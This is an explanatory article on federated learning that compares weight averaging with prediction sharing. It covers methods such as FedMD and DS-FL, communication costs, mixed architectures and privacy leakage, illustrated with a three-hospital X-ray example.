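# Sharing predictions instead of weights in federated learning: model secrecy, mixed architectures and remaining leakage

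## What do clients reveal when they share model weights?

Federated learning trains machine-learning models on data that several parties hold and cannot or will not pool. Each party, called a client, trains a model on its own records and sends some product of that training to a server, which combines what it receives and returns the result. In the usual version, weight sharing, clients send their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds to any input. In prediction sharing, clients send only their models' outputs on a public dataset, which every participant can see. Prediction sharing appeals mainly to clients that want to protect their models as well as their data, because sharing weights reveals the model.

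McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning to train models on the photos and typed messages on mobile phones without collecting them. The company that runs the server designs the model and the phones help to train it, so a phone's owner has no model of their own to keep secret. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, distinguish this setting from federated learning between organisations, typically 2 to 100, such as medical or financial institutions. Medicine is an obvious candidate for the second setting. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, notes that the total number of patients may be large while their records are scattered across many health systems.

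Suppose three hospitals each own a model that sorts chest X-rays into pneumonia, tuberculosis or neither. Hospital A has 6,000 labelled images, Hospital B 3,000 and Hospital C 1,000. Each designed its model around its own scanners and patients, and Hospital A licenses its model to clinics for a fee. All three would gain from the others' experience. In a similar real project, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) advised Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital in autumn 2022 on a joint model to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days.

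### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm for weight sharing is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues proposed. At the start of round $t$ the server sends the current weights $w_t$ to the participating clients. With millions of phones it picks a random fraction of them each time, while a handful of hospitals can all take part. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ records, splits them into small batches. For each batch $b$ it computes the gradient of the error, meaning the direction in which a change of the weights would increase the error fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way:

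$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\ell$ is the error and $\eta$ the size of the step. After one or more passes through its data the client sends its new weights, $w_{t+1}^k$, to the server. The server then averages, giving clients with more data more influence:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k$$

If local training leaves a weight at 0.50 in Hospital A, 0.20 in Hospital B and 0.80 in Hospital C, the new shared value is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.44. The server does the same for every other weight. Even the small image network that McMahan and colleagues used for handwritten digits had 1,663,370 weights. The next round begins from the averaged model.

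Averaging weights depends on a common starting point. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks of the same design on separate sets of 600 images. When the networks started from different random weights, their average performed badly. When they started from the same random weights, the average had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. *A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) discusses one reason for the failure, which is that a neuron that detects some feature in one network may sit at a different position in the other. FedAvg avoids the problem by restarting every client from $w_t$. A hospital that already has a finished model therefore cannot simply add it to the average, and has to adopt and train the common model instead.

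### What the recipient of the weights holds

A neural network model consists of its weights and its architecture, which is the arrangement of its layers and connections. Anyone who has both can run the model on any number of X-rays without the owner's knowledge, or train it further for another purpose. Security researchers call this white-box access. Black-box access lets someone submit inputs and see outputs, but not the workings in between. Avent and colleagues add that an owner may want to restrict access to the weights because an adversary who has them can more easily search for inputs that produce unexpected outputs.

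In plain FedAvg, the server has white-box access to every client's locally trained model in every round. This is true even if Hospital A sends only the change in its weights, because the server has $w_t$ and can add the change to it. Cryptographic protocols can hide the individual contributions, but they require extra computation.

The other hospitals receive the average, which is a working model built partly from Hospital A's data. In a federation of two, a client that knows how many records each side holds can also recover its partner's exact weights by subtracting its own contribution from the average. For example, if two hospitals with equal numbers of records get an average of 0.44 for some weight, and the first sent 0.50, the second must have sent 0.38. With three hospitals, the same subtraction gives only a combination of the other two hospitals' weights.

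The averaging formula also requires clients to use the same architecture, because it combines weights by their position in each model, and weights in the same position must have the same role. If the first layer of Hospital A's network has 128 filters and that of Hospital B's has 64, half of Hospital A's filters have no counterpart. In the systematic review *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, Freire, Andrade and colleagues (2026) list the need for a common architecture as one of three persistent problems with weight averaging, along with communication overhead and differences between the clients' data. Wu, He and Chen (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning for Intelligent IoT Applications*, point out that devices with different computing power and surroundings call for different models, and that their owners may not want to disclose the models' details. Hospitals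 face a similar problem because, according to Manjah, Remacle and colleagues in *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data*, existing frameworks make a whole consortium agree on its machine-learning pipeline and overlook what each member needs.

Weights and gradients can expose training data too. McMahan and colleagues gave a simple example. If a model's input is a list of the words in a message, and the client sends the total gradient on its data, the non-zero entries show exactly which words the user typed. Recovering images takes more work. In a gradient inversion attack, the attacker starts with a guessed image and adjusts it until its gradient matches the one the client sent. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists extensions of the attack to large batches, to updates collected over several rounds and to text.

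How much of this carries over to practice is disputed. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested modern image classifiers and object detectors and judged reconstruction improbable in up-to-date configurations, even when the client computes its update from a single image. Their result assumes that the server follows the protocol and has no generative model of what the clients' images look like. They leave open whether it extends to other kinds of data, such as the Swedish hospitals' tabular records. In the hospitals' case, IMY's *English Summary* of March 2023 concluded that either hospital could, with some effort, obtain personal data from the other's contribution, and that combining the locally trained models therefore amounted to disclosing personal data. Valadi and colleagues report that the project did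 not proceed as a result, and that Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to the technique.

### Who might be looking

What a client reveals depends on who is observing. The server sees the most because every client's messages pass through it. Other clients see what the server sends back, and *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Cross-Silo Federated Learning with Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) observes that organisations in a federation may want to find out about their competitors' training data. An outsider sees none of the training traffic and can only query the finished model, for example as a customer who submits X-rays and gets diagnoses back. These roles can overlap. A hospital in the federation may also run the server, and Avent and colleagues consider an adversary that watches the server while controlling some of the clients.

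An honest-but-curious (or "semi-honest") server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious server departs from the protocol to learn more. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) describes a server that sends different parameters to different clients and infers information about their data from how their updates differ. Valadi and colleagues note that clients can detect some of this manipulation because it leaves anomalies in the model or its gradients. An honest-but-curious server leaves no such anomalies, so Hospital A cannot tell whether the server deleted the hospital's weights after averaging or kept a copy.

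### Passing on what a model has learned without its weights

Weight sharing treats a model's knowledge as a list of numbers. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, proposed thinking of it as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which one network can learn from another even if the two are built differently. They wanted to compress a large network, or a group of networks, into a small one that needed little computation to run, and were not concerned with privacy. The technique, knowledge distillation, trains a "student" model to match the outputs of a "teacher".

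For each input a classifier first produces logits, raw scores with one entry per class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. The resulting list of probabilities, used as a training target, is a soft label, whereas an ordinary (hard) label names a single correct class. Suppose Hospital A's model is the teacher, Hospital B's is the student, and both look at an X-ray of a patient with pneumonia:

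| | Pneumonia | Tuberculosis | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher's logits | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Student's logits | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Student's probabilities, T = 2 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |

The hard label conveys only that this is pneumonia. The teacher's soft label adds that the image looks a good deal more like tuberculosis than like a healthy chest, and the higher temperature makes that ranking easier for the student to pick up. The usual training loss combines both sources of information. With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's and $y$ for the correct class, it reads

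$$L = (1-\alpha)\left(-\ln q_y^{(1)}\right) + \alpha\, T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \ln \frac{p_i^{(T)}}{q_i^{(T)}}$$

where the superscripts give the temperature and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The first term penalises the student for giving the correct class a low probability. The sum in the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when student and teacher agree and grows as they part. The factor $T^2$ keeps the second term from fading at high temperatures, where its gradients shrink roughly as $1/T^2$.

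In the example, the student is as confident of pneumonia as the teacher, so the first term is 0.143 for both. But the student ranks the other two classes in the wrong order, and the divergence at $T = 2$ is 0.155. Multiplied by $T^2 = 4$, this becomes 0.619, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the total loss is 0.381. Most of that loss comes from the ranking mistake, which the hard label alone would not have exposed. Where no correct labels exist, the first term drops out and the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. At very high temperatures, the second term comes close to a squared difference between the two models' logits, provided each set of logits averages zero, which is why some schemes match logits directly.

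The method can transfer a surprising amount of what a model has learned. In Hinton and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels, its errors fell to 74. Even when they removed every 3 from its training images, the smaller network recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test, after they corrected its bias against answering "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network assigned to "3" on pictures of other digits. A hospital with hardly any tuberculosis cases could benefit in the same way. The experiment is also an early sign of how much a model's outputs reveal about what it has learned.

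A student can learn from several teachers at once. Hinton and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten speech-recognition networks, which raised accuracy from 58.9% for a single network to 61.1%. A single student trained on the averaged predictions reached 60.8%. The loss doesn't include any network's weights or layers, so teacher and student can have different designs as long as they use the same inputs and the same list of classes.

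### Li and Wang's proposal

Li and Wang (2019), in *FedMD*, built a form of federated learning on this freedom. Others had exchanged predictions before them, and Avent and colleagues mention the idea as a remedy for slow and unreliable wireless links, since predictions are much smaller than weights. Li and Wang wanted to accommodate businesses that have the capacity and desire to design their own models, though they accepted that a single prescribed architecture makes sense for millions of phones. One of their examples is a group of medical institutions that each need a model to their own specification and may refuse to share its details because of privacy and intellectual property concerns. Another is a vendor of customer-service chatbots with dozens of client companies. Each company's model does a different job, and the vendor ordinarily trains it only on that company's data, although all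 of them could benefit from the others' data.

Li and Wang asked how to run federated learning when each participant's model is "a blackbox to others". In their method, clients exchange class scores on a public dataset and use distillation to learn from the combined scores, while the server does not control how anyone builds a model. Shao and colleagues say this kind of exchange protects clients' models against white-box attacks, but warn that it may reduce accuracy when the clients' data differ strongly. Li and Wang measured accuracy but did not test how much an observer could infer from the scores.

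## How does a round of prediction sharing work?

In FedMD, Li and Wang's method, clients train alone before they exchange anything. Each hospital trains its model to convergence first on the public dataset and then on its private records. Li and Wang considered the public step essential because a client might hold only a few private examples of each class. This step requires a public dataset with correct labels, such as published chest X-rays with their diagnoses.

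The models can have any internal design, but they must all output scores for the same classes in the same order, so that the first score means pneumonia in every hospital. Lin, Kong and colleagues point out in *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning* that each FedMD client's classifier also needs an output for every class in either the public or the private dataset, because the client trains on both. In one of Li and Wang's experiments, the public images showed handwritten digits and the private ones handwritten letters, so every model needed outputs for both.

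The collaboration then proceeds in rounds of five steps:

1. Communicate: the server picks a random subset of the public dataset, 5,000 images in the experiments. Each hospital runs its model on them and sends the server its logits, one per class for each image.
2. Aggregate: for each image $x$ the server averages the logits $f_k(x)$ of the $m$ hospitals into a consensus, $\tilde f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_k f_k(x)$.
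3. Distribute: every hospital downloads the consensus.
4. Digest: each hospital trains its model on the same public images to bring its logits closer to the consensus.
5. Revisit: each hospital trains for a few passes on its private records, and the next round begins with a new random subset.

Suppose Hospital A's logits for pneumonia, tuberculosis and neither on one public X-ray are (4, 2, 0), Hospital B's are (4, 0, 2) and Hospital C's are (1, 4, 1). The consensus is their average, (3, 2, 1). Hospital C's model had favoured tuberculosis, and the digest step pushes it towards pneumonia. The models at Hospitals A and B now give pneumonia a slightly lower probability. Unlike in FedAvg, Hospital C's logits count as much as Hospital A's, although Hospital C has a sixth of the data. Li and Wang allow for unequal weights but used them only once, to reduce slightly the influence of two weaker models.

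At the end of the round, the server has a table of 5,000 × 3 logits from each hospital and can link each table to its sender. It has no weights and does not need details of any hospital's architecture. The hospitals see only the consensus. In a federation of two, however, each hospital can subtract its own contribution from the consensus to recover the other's logits, just as it could recover the other's weights in FedAvg.

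The digest and revisit steps train a model toward different goals, and Li and Wang observed that its accuracy sometimes dropped for a round or two before recovering. If this becomes a problem, they recommend larger batches in the digest step and fewer passes in the revisit step.

### Working without public labels

Public images are easier to find without expert diagnoses than with them. Itahara, Nishio and colleagues (2020), in *Distillation-Based Semi-Supervised Federated Learning*, proposed DS-FL, a method that doesn't need labels for the public images. Clients skip the initial public training and start by training on their private records. They then predict classes for a random batch of public images (1,000 per round in the experiments), upload the predictions, download the consensus and train on it as labels. The extra labelled data improve their models.

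Apart from the start, the cycle is the same as in FedMD: private training, prediction, averaging, public training, and private training again. However, a DS-FL client finishes by training on the consensus, whereas a FedMD client finishes on its own data. The DS-FL server also trains its own global classifier on the consensus, which a FedMD server does not do. Itahara and colleagues report the accuracy of this global model.

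The two methods also differ in what they call logits. Itahara and colleagues use the word for probabilities, while FedMD clients send the raw scores. Raw scores contain slightly more information, because different scores, such as (4, 2, 0) and (14, 12, 10), can give identical probabilities. Li and Wang did not expect the choice to have much effect on training.

### How much traffic it saves

A client sends one number per class for each public input, usually in 4 bytes. With $n$ public inputs and $C$ classes, each upload is therefore

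$$n \times C \times 4 \text{ bytes}$$

With 5,000 inputs and 10 classes, each participant uploads 200 kB of predictions and downloads a consensus of the same size. *Communication-Efficient Federated Distillation* (Sattler, Marban and colleagues, 2020) gives 11.1 million weights for ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network. At 4 bytes each, those weights take up about 44 MB, 220 times as much as the predictions. The three hospitals, with only three classes, would upload 60 kB each.

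The traffic in a round of prediction sharing does not depend on the size of the model. Itahara and colleagues calculated the traffic for 100 clients that each upload their results and receive one common broadcast. Weight sharing took 236 MB per round with a small network and 1.1 GB with a larger one, while their prediction-sharing method, DS-FL, took 4.0 MB with either.

The number of classes does appear in it, and with enough classes the saving disappears. Medjadji, Kubler and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Federated Knowledge Distillation with Distributed Neural Architecture Search*, measured the traffic per round for several networks:

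| Network and task | Classes | Sharing weights | Sharing predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 71.6 MB | 1.62 MB |
| ShuffleNetV2, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 11.3 MB | 1.62 MB |
| LeNet5, handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 47 | 8.9 MB | 13.2 MB |

The last row combines a small network with a fairly large number of classes, so sharing weights sends less data than sharing predictions. Medjadji and colleagues note that participants can work this out before training starts. If weights and predictions use the same number of bytes, sharing predictions sends less data as long as $n \times C$ is smaller than the number of weights. For ResNet-18 and 5,000 public inputs, the two methods send the same amount at about 2,200 classes.

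Few medical classifiers have that many classes, but a language model scores every entry in its vocabulary at each position in a text, which for GPT-2 means about 50,000 words and word fragments. *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (2026) calculates the upload size for 2,048 public inputs. Even at one byte per logit, each client uploads 98.2 MiB per round, which takes about 39 minutes over a satellite link of 352 kilobits per second. An update that uses 4 bits per weight is smaller for any model with fewer than about 206 million weights, and the smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million. For much larger models, sharing predictions takes less data. *Matching Rates and Optimal Allocation for Federated Probe-Logit Distillation* (2026) notes that the upload size depends on the number of public inputs, not the number of parameters. With the same vocabulary, a model of 7 billion weights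 would still need 98.2 MiB for its predictions, compared with 3.5 GB for the 4-bit update.

These figures leave out the public dataset, which every client has to obtain once. In Itahara and colleagues' experiments, sending out 20,000 small greyscale images took 63 MB, as much as 16 rounds of DS-FL. Sattler and colleagues don't count this transfer because clients could store the data long before training begins. That is reasonable for phones with slow connections, but medical images are large. If 5,000 public X-rays took up 1 MB each, a hospital would have to download 5 GB, as much as it would send and receive in 56 rounds of sharing ResNet-18's weights. Hospitals with fast connections may therefore save little or nothing by sharing predictions, and their reasons for doing so would be to allow mixed architectures and to avoid sending out their models.

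### Sending coarser predictions

Clients can reduce the traffic further by quantising their predictions, which means rounding each number to one of a few permitted values. Sattler and colleagues rounded each probability to $b$ bits while keeping each input's probabilities summing to 1. With one bit, the most probable class gets a 1 and the others get 0, so the client needs to send only the index of the class that got the 1. For ten classes, this takes about 3.3 bits per input instead of 320, which shrinks 5,000 predictions from 200 kB to about 2 kB.

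If the public inputs stay the same from round to round, a client can also send only the labels that have changed, a technique called delta coding. The messages become shorter as training converges. They are also much shorter when a client's private data come mostly from one or two classes, because its predictions are then more repetitive. The length of a compressed message can therefore reveal something about a client's data.

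Sattler and colleagues compared how much data each client uploaded, on average, before a ResNet-18 reached 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10. There were twenty clients, each with nearly the same mix of classes. Weight sharing needed 760 MB, full-precision soft labels 44.8 MB and one-bit labels 0.56 MB. With one-bit uploads, the server still returned full-precision soft labels, so the clients downloaded 54.4 MB. When the server also quantised the labels it returned, the upload and download were 1.36 MB each. Delta coding reduced these to 0.82 MB up and 0.39 MB down.

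In Sattler and colleagues' tests, halving the number of bits reduced accuracy much less than halving the number of public inputs, although both save the same amount of traffic. With 51,200 public inputs, the coarsest labels gave the highest accuracy, even though they discard the small probabilities that make soft labels informative.

In *TallyTrain* (Achanta and Reed, 2026), each client sends only its top label, the number of its most probable class, which takes one byte for up to 256 classes. The share of votes for each class becomes the consensus. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the clients sent 0.78 MB in total and reached 33.2% accuracy. In Achanta and Reed's version of FedMD, which shares full probabilities, the clients sent 311 MB and reached 31.8%. However, clients that exchanged nothing and trained only on the public labels reached 32.0%. Sharing full probabilities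 therefore brought no gain in this test, so it is a weak baseline for comparison.

For the X-ray in the earlier example, the three kinds of message lead to these results:

| What the hospitals send | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Combined | Upload for 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | (4, 2, 0) | (4, 0, 2) | (1, 4, 1) | (3, 2, 1) | 60 kB |
| Probabilities | (0.867, 0.117, 0.016) | (0.867, 0.016, 0.117) | (0.045, 0.909, 0.045) | (0.593, 0.348, 0.059) | 60 kB |
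| Top label | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Tuberculosis | (0.667, 0.333, 0) | 5 kB |

All three rank pneumonia first. If they share only their top labels, the server can no longer see that Hospital A ranked tuberculosis second and Hospital B did not.

### Other arrangements

Clients in some schemes send predictions only once. In an early one-shot method by Guha and colleagues, the server distils the clients' finished models in a single round, using unlabelled data. The server runs the models itself, but clients could instead run them and send the outputs. The server would then see one set of predictions from each hospital rather than a series that shows how that hospital's model changes between rounds.

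Other schemes use the predictions to train a large model on the server. In FedGEMS, which Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *FEDGEMS*, designed for clients with little computing power, 16 clients with small networks teach a much deeper one. The public dataset has labels, so the server can check its own answers:

- If the server's model classifies a public input correctly, it trains on the correct label and the server stores the model's logits.
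- If the model gets an input wrong that it used to get right, it trains on its own stored logits as well as the label.
- If it has never got the input right, the server asks for the clients' logits. It ignores the clients that chose the wrong class and gives more weight to the more confident of the others.

The server then sends its model's logits to the clients, which train on them and on the public labels before training on their private data again. The clients upload logits only for inputs that are difficult for the server's model, and they never see an average of one another's predictions. Whoever runs the server gets a model that has learned from all the clients. Hospital A, which earns fees from its own model, may not want to help a possible competitor build a larger one.

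A server model can also help clients that miss some rounds. In Sattler and colleagues' method, the server trains its own model on each consensus and sends out that model's predictions, which carry over what it learned in earlier rounds. Each participating client starts again from random weights, learns from these predictions and then trains on its private data. This suits phones that join only some rounds, but not a hospital that wants to keep improving its existing model, because it would have to discard that model every round.

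In *FedEMA-Distill* (2026), clients keep their locally trained weights and upload only 0.09 to 0.46 MB of predictions per round. But the server sends back its full model, so every client has to use the server's architecture, and the download is as large as in FedAvg.

Some schemes need no public dataset. Jeong and colleagues had clients average their models' outputs over their private records of each class and send one average per class. The averages take up only 400 bytes for ten classes, but Itahara and colleagues found that clients learned little from them when each client had only one or two classes, because the averages hardly differed from the labels the clients already had. In *Distributed Subliminal Learning* (2026), clients send logits on pseudo-random inputs that the server can also generate. This method makes uploads smaller but loses some accuracy.

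### Methods that still upload the model

Many methods with "distillation" in their name still reveal the clients' models to the server. The best-known example is FedDF, by Lin and colleagues, in which clients train locally and upload their complete models, as in FedAvg. The server runs the models on unlabelled or artificially generated inputs, averages their logits and trains a student model to match the average. If all clients use the same architecture, the student starts from the average of their weights. If they use several, the server keeps one student for each architecture and trains each on the predictions of all the clients' models.

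FedDF therefore allows mixed architectures, but the server has white-box access to every model, including any training data that the model has memorised. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this risk and mention that clients could compute the logits themselves. FedDF also does not reduce the traffic per round. In an experiment with MobileNetV2 by Medjadji and colleagues, it used 72.0 MB per round, slightly more than FedAvg, although their literature overview classifies its communication overhead as low.

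Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Heterogeneous Compression for Resource-Efficient Federated Knowledge Distillation*, compress what clients upload in a scheme of this type. Each client sends selected entries of its gradient, for example the largest ones. The server knows the weights $\omega_t$ from which the client started, because it sent them, and it subtracts the compressed gradient $\tilde g_t$, times the step size $\eta_t$, to rebuild the client's model:

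$$\tilde\omega_t = \omega_t - \eta_t\, \tilde g_t$$

The server then runs the rebuilt model on the public dataset to compute the logits itself. Compression makes the rebuilt model approximate but offers little protection, because each client saves the gradient entries it left out and adds them to later gradients.

Several other methods send models or parts of them. According to Achanta and Reed, clients in FedKD exchange compressed gradients of a small shared student model. *Distributed Subliminal Learning* lists FedGen and DFRD, which use a generator to produce artificial training inputs, among the methods that also communicate models. Before joining any such scheme, Hospital A should find out where the logits are computed, because a server that computes them must have the hospital's model.

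## How can models with different architectures learn from one another?

Weight averaging requires networks with the same architecture and the same starting weights. The starting weights matter because the units in a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, so two networks trained separately may have the same units in different positions.

A tiny network with one input and two hidden units shows how badly the average can go wrong. Each unit multiplies the input $x$ by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The network then multiplies the two outputs by further weights and adds them:

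$$f(x) = v_1 \max(0, w_1 x) + v_2 \max(0, w_2 x)$$

Suppose Hospital B's network has the same two units as Hospital A's, in the opposite order:

| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | $f(1)$ | $f(-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Hospital B | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Average of the weights | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The two hospitals' networks give the same answer to every input, but averaging their weights produces a network that always outputs zero. Averaging their outputs gives the correct answers, 2 and 3. A layer of 128 units can be ordered in more than $10^{215}$ ways, so two networks trained separately are very unlikely to have their units in the same order.

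Outputs don't have this problem, because all the hospitals list their scores in the same order. *Convergence Theory of Knowledge Distillation in Asynchronous P2P Gossip Learning Network* (2026) notes that classifiers share a space of class probabilities even when they have different numbers of weights. Zhmoginov, Sandler and colleagues (2022) write in *Decentralized Learning with Multi-Headed Distillation* that the models can also use different types of data. For example, Hospital B's model could read the radiologist's report instead of the X-ray, if the public dataset contained both for each patient.

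### Matching the classes

The models' outputs still have to be compatible, which *Federated Learning and Class Imbalances* (Zhu and Kaggie, 2025) calls the key limitation of this approach. Clients with different lists of classes need a rule for converting one list into another.

Suppose Hospital B's model distinguishes bacterial from viral pneumonia and gives an X-ray the probabilities 0.50 (bacterial), 0.30 (viral), 0.15 (tuberculosis) and 0.05 (neither). Hospital B can add the first two and send (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). It has to add probabilities rather than logits, because the sum of two logits is not the logit of the combined class. The consensus it receives doesn't separate the two types of pneumonia, so Hospital B can use it to train only the sum of its two pneumonia probabilities. If Hospital B's model also detected broken ribs, it could learn nothing about them from the other hospitals'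 predictions.

### FedMD's ten networks

Li and Wang tested FedMD with ten clients, each with its own convolutional network, a common type of image classifier. The networks had two to four convolutional layers with 64 to 512 filters each. For one pair of tasks the public dataset was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the private images were letters from a similar set, FEMNIST. For the other pair, the public dataset was CIFAR-10 and the private photographs came from CIFAR-100. Each pair had an IID task, in which all clients' data had the same distribution, and a non-IID task, in which they differed:

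| Task | Each client's private data | Test | Accuracy if all private data were pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, IID | 3 images of each letter from a to f | The same letters | 87.5–90.3% |
| Letters, non-IID | About 20 images per letter, all by one writer | Letters by all writers | 82.5–90.1% |
| Photographs, IID | 3 images from each of 6 classes | The same classes | 77.8–84.7% |
| Photographs, non-IID | 20 images from each of 6 broad classes, all of one kind | All kinds in each broad class | 47.8–59.1% |

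In the last task, a client might have only wolves as examples of large carnivores but have to recognise a lion as a large carnivore too. It could learn this only from the other clients.

Li and Wang found that collaboration raised the models' accuracy by an average of 20% over what it had been before the first round, and usually brought it to within a few percent of what the same network achieved with pooled data. They plotted accuracy under FedMD as curves and gave exact figures only for pooled training. Zhmoginov and colleagues put FedMD's average accuracy on the non-IID photographs at 50.2%, compared with 56.5% for pooled data.

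The results for individual networks show how much the designs differed. These are five of the ten that classified photographs:

| Network | Filters in each layer | CIFAR-10, after public training | Pooled data, IID | Pooled data, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128, 256 | 71.5% | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| 2 | 64, 64, 64 | 75.5% | 77.8% | 58.1% |
| 6 | 64, 128, 192 | 77.5% | 84.5% | 59.1% |
| 8 | 128, 128, 128 | 78.8% | 84.7% | 58.6% |
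| 9 | 64, 64, 64, 64 | 75.4% | 80.7% | 53.5% |

Network 0 had the simplest design and, when trained on pooled data, the lowest accuracy on the non-IID photographs. It was one of the two weaker models whose influence on the consensus Li and Wang had reduced. With FedMD, it consistently did better than with pooled data and was among the best of the ten models for most of the training, which Li and Wang could not explain.

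They also tried adding much weaker models, such as networks with two fully connected layers and no convolutions. These tended to lower the whole group's accuracy when they had as much influence on the consensus as the other models, and giving them less weight helped.

### Multi-headed distillation

Training Hospital A's classifier to match its partners' predictions may make it worse for Hospital A's own patients. Multi-headed distillation, a method from Zhmoginov and colleagues, is meant to avoid this by giving each network several heads. A head is the last part of a classifier and turns the network's internal description of an image, called an embedding, into class scores.

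The main head trains on the client's private data. The first auxiliary head learns to match the main heads' predictions on unlabelled public images, the second learns to match the first auxiliary heads, and so on. For each image, an auxiliary head copies only the most confident prediction available. The clients also train their networks to produce similar embeddings for the same public image. All the heads use the same embedding, so the main head can benefit from what the auxiliary heads learn.

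Zhmoginov and colleagues repeated Li and Wang's non-IID photograph task with the same ten architectures. Multi-headed distillation reached an average accuracy of 57.0%, which was 3.6 percentage points below the 60.6% reached with pooled data. FedMD's gap was 6.3 points. The gaps are a fairer comparison than the accuracies because differences in the training procedure raised the pooled result too. The ten models' accuracies also varied less than with FedMD, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points instead of 2.7.

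To see what happens when clients have models of different sizes, they used ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each of four clients had mainly 500 of the classes, and the test covered all 1,000 equally. Three clients had a ResNet-18 and one had the larger ResNet-34:

- The three small models averaged 66.7%, compared with 66.2% when the fourth client also had a ResNet-18.
- The large model reached 68.6%, compared with 39.4% when it trained alone.

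Having a larger partner helped the small models only slightly. The large model gained far more from collaborating, but mostly because its partners had examples of classes that were rare in its own data. It also did better than four ResNet-18s that averaged their weights and reached 67.7%.

These experiments didn't keep the models secret. To save computation, each client stored recent copies of the other clients' models and ran them itself. In a real federation, the owners could run the models and send the outputs. Matching embeddings would still require them to share part of the network's internal workings, and the embeddings would need to be the same length or have an extra layer to convert them.

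### Which clients gain and which lose

Zhu and Kaggie give results for each client in a federation of four different networks. The private data came from CIFAR-10 and the public data from CIFAR-100. They deliberately made 10% or 20% of the private labels wrong, either by swapping them for a particular similar class or by choosing another class at random. The table shows each client's accuracy when it trained alone and how many percentage points it gained or lost with FedMD:

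| Network | Alone | 10% swapped | 10% random | 20% swapped | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10 | 75.9–79.5% | +0.8 | −2.0 | −3.1 | −5.6 |
| ResNet-12 | 76.7–79.0% | +0.3 | −0.9 | −3.5 | −7.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.5–74.5% | +6.3 | +3.2 | +5.6 | +2.8 |
| ShuffleNet | 64.3–66.6% | +5.1 | +5.8 | +4.5 | +5.0 |

The two weaker clients gained accuracy in every case, while the two stronger ones gained almost nothing or lost accuracy. With 20% random labels, the clients' average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 71.4%. A hospital with a good model could therefore make it less accurate by joining.

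The wrong labels probably caused much of the harm. Zhu and Kaggie also tested RHFL+, which tolerates wrong labels during training and gives more weight to clients that seem reliable. With 20% random labels, each of the four clients scored 4.7 to 6.0 points higher than when it trained alone. Without the weighting, their average was only 0.6 points lower, so tolerating wrong labels mattered more than weighting clients by apparent reliability.

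A model's size alone does not predict how much it gains. The large model in Zhmoginov and colleagues' federation gained a great deal because its partners had learned classes that were rare in its own training data, whereas Zhu and Kaggie's stronger clients had less to learn from their partners. Hospital A could measure its model's accuracy on its own held-out patients before and after each round, and return to the earlier version if accuracy fell.

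### Does mixing architectures cost accuracy?

*FedProtoKD* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2025) compares mixed networks, from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, with identical ones. The tests used ten clients with non-IID data from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Mixing had little effect on the clients' accuracy, which ranged across eight tests from 1.4 points lower to 1.0 point higher than with identical networks. Besides predictions, the clients sent a prototype for each class, which is the average embedding of their private images in that class. The larger networks' embeddings had 2,048 numbers, so an extra trainable layer converted all embeddings to 512.

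When all clients had identical networks, weight averaging was 0.3 to 4.2 points more accurate than FedProtoKD in all eight tests. Zhmoginov and colleagues also found that weight averaging (FedAvg) did better than multi-headed distillation when every client had the same network. In a test with eight ResNet-34 clients whose data differed greatly, FedAvg reached 68.0% accuracy and multi-headed distillation reached 54.5%. Multi-headed distillation reached 63.4% with three times as much training and all of ImageNet as public data, but that setup was unrealistic because the public images included the clients' private ones.

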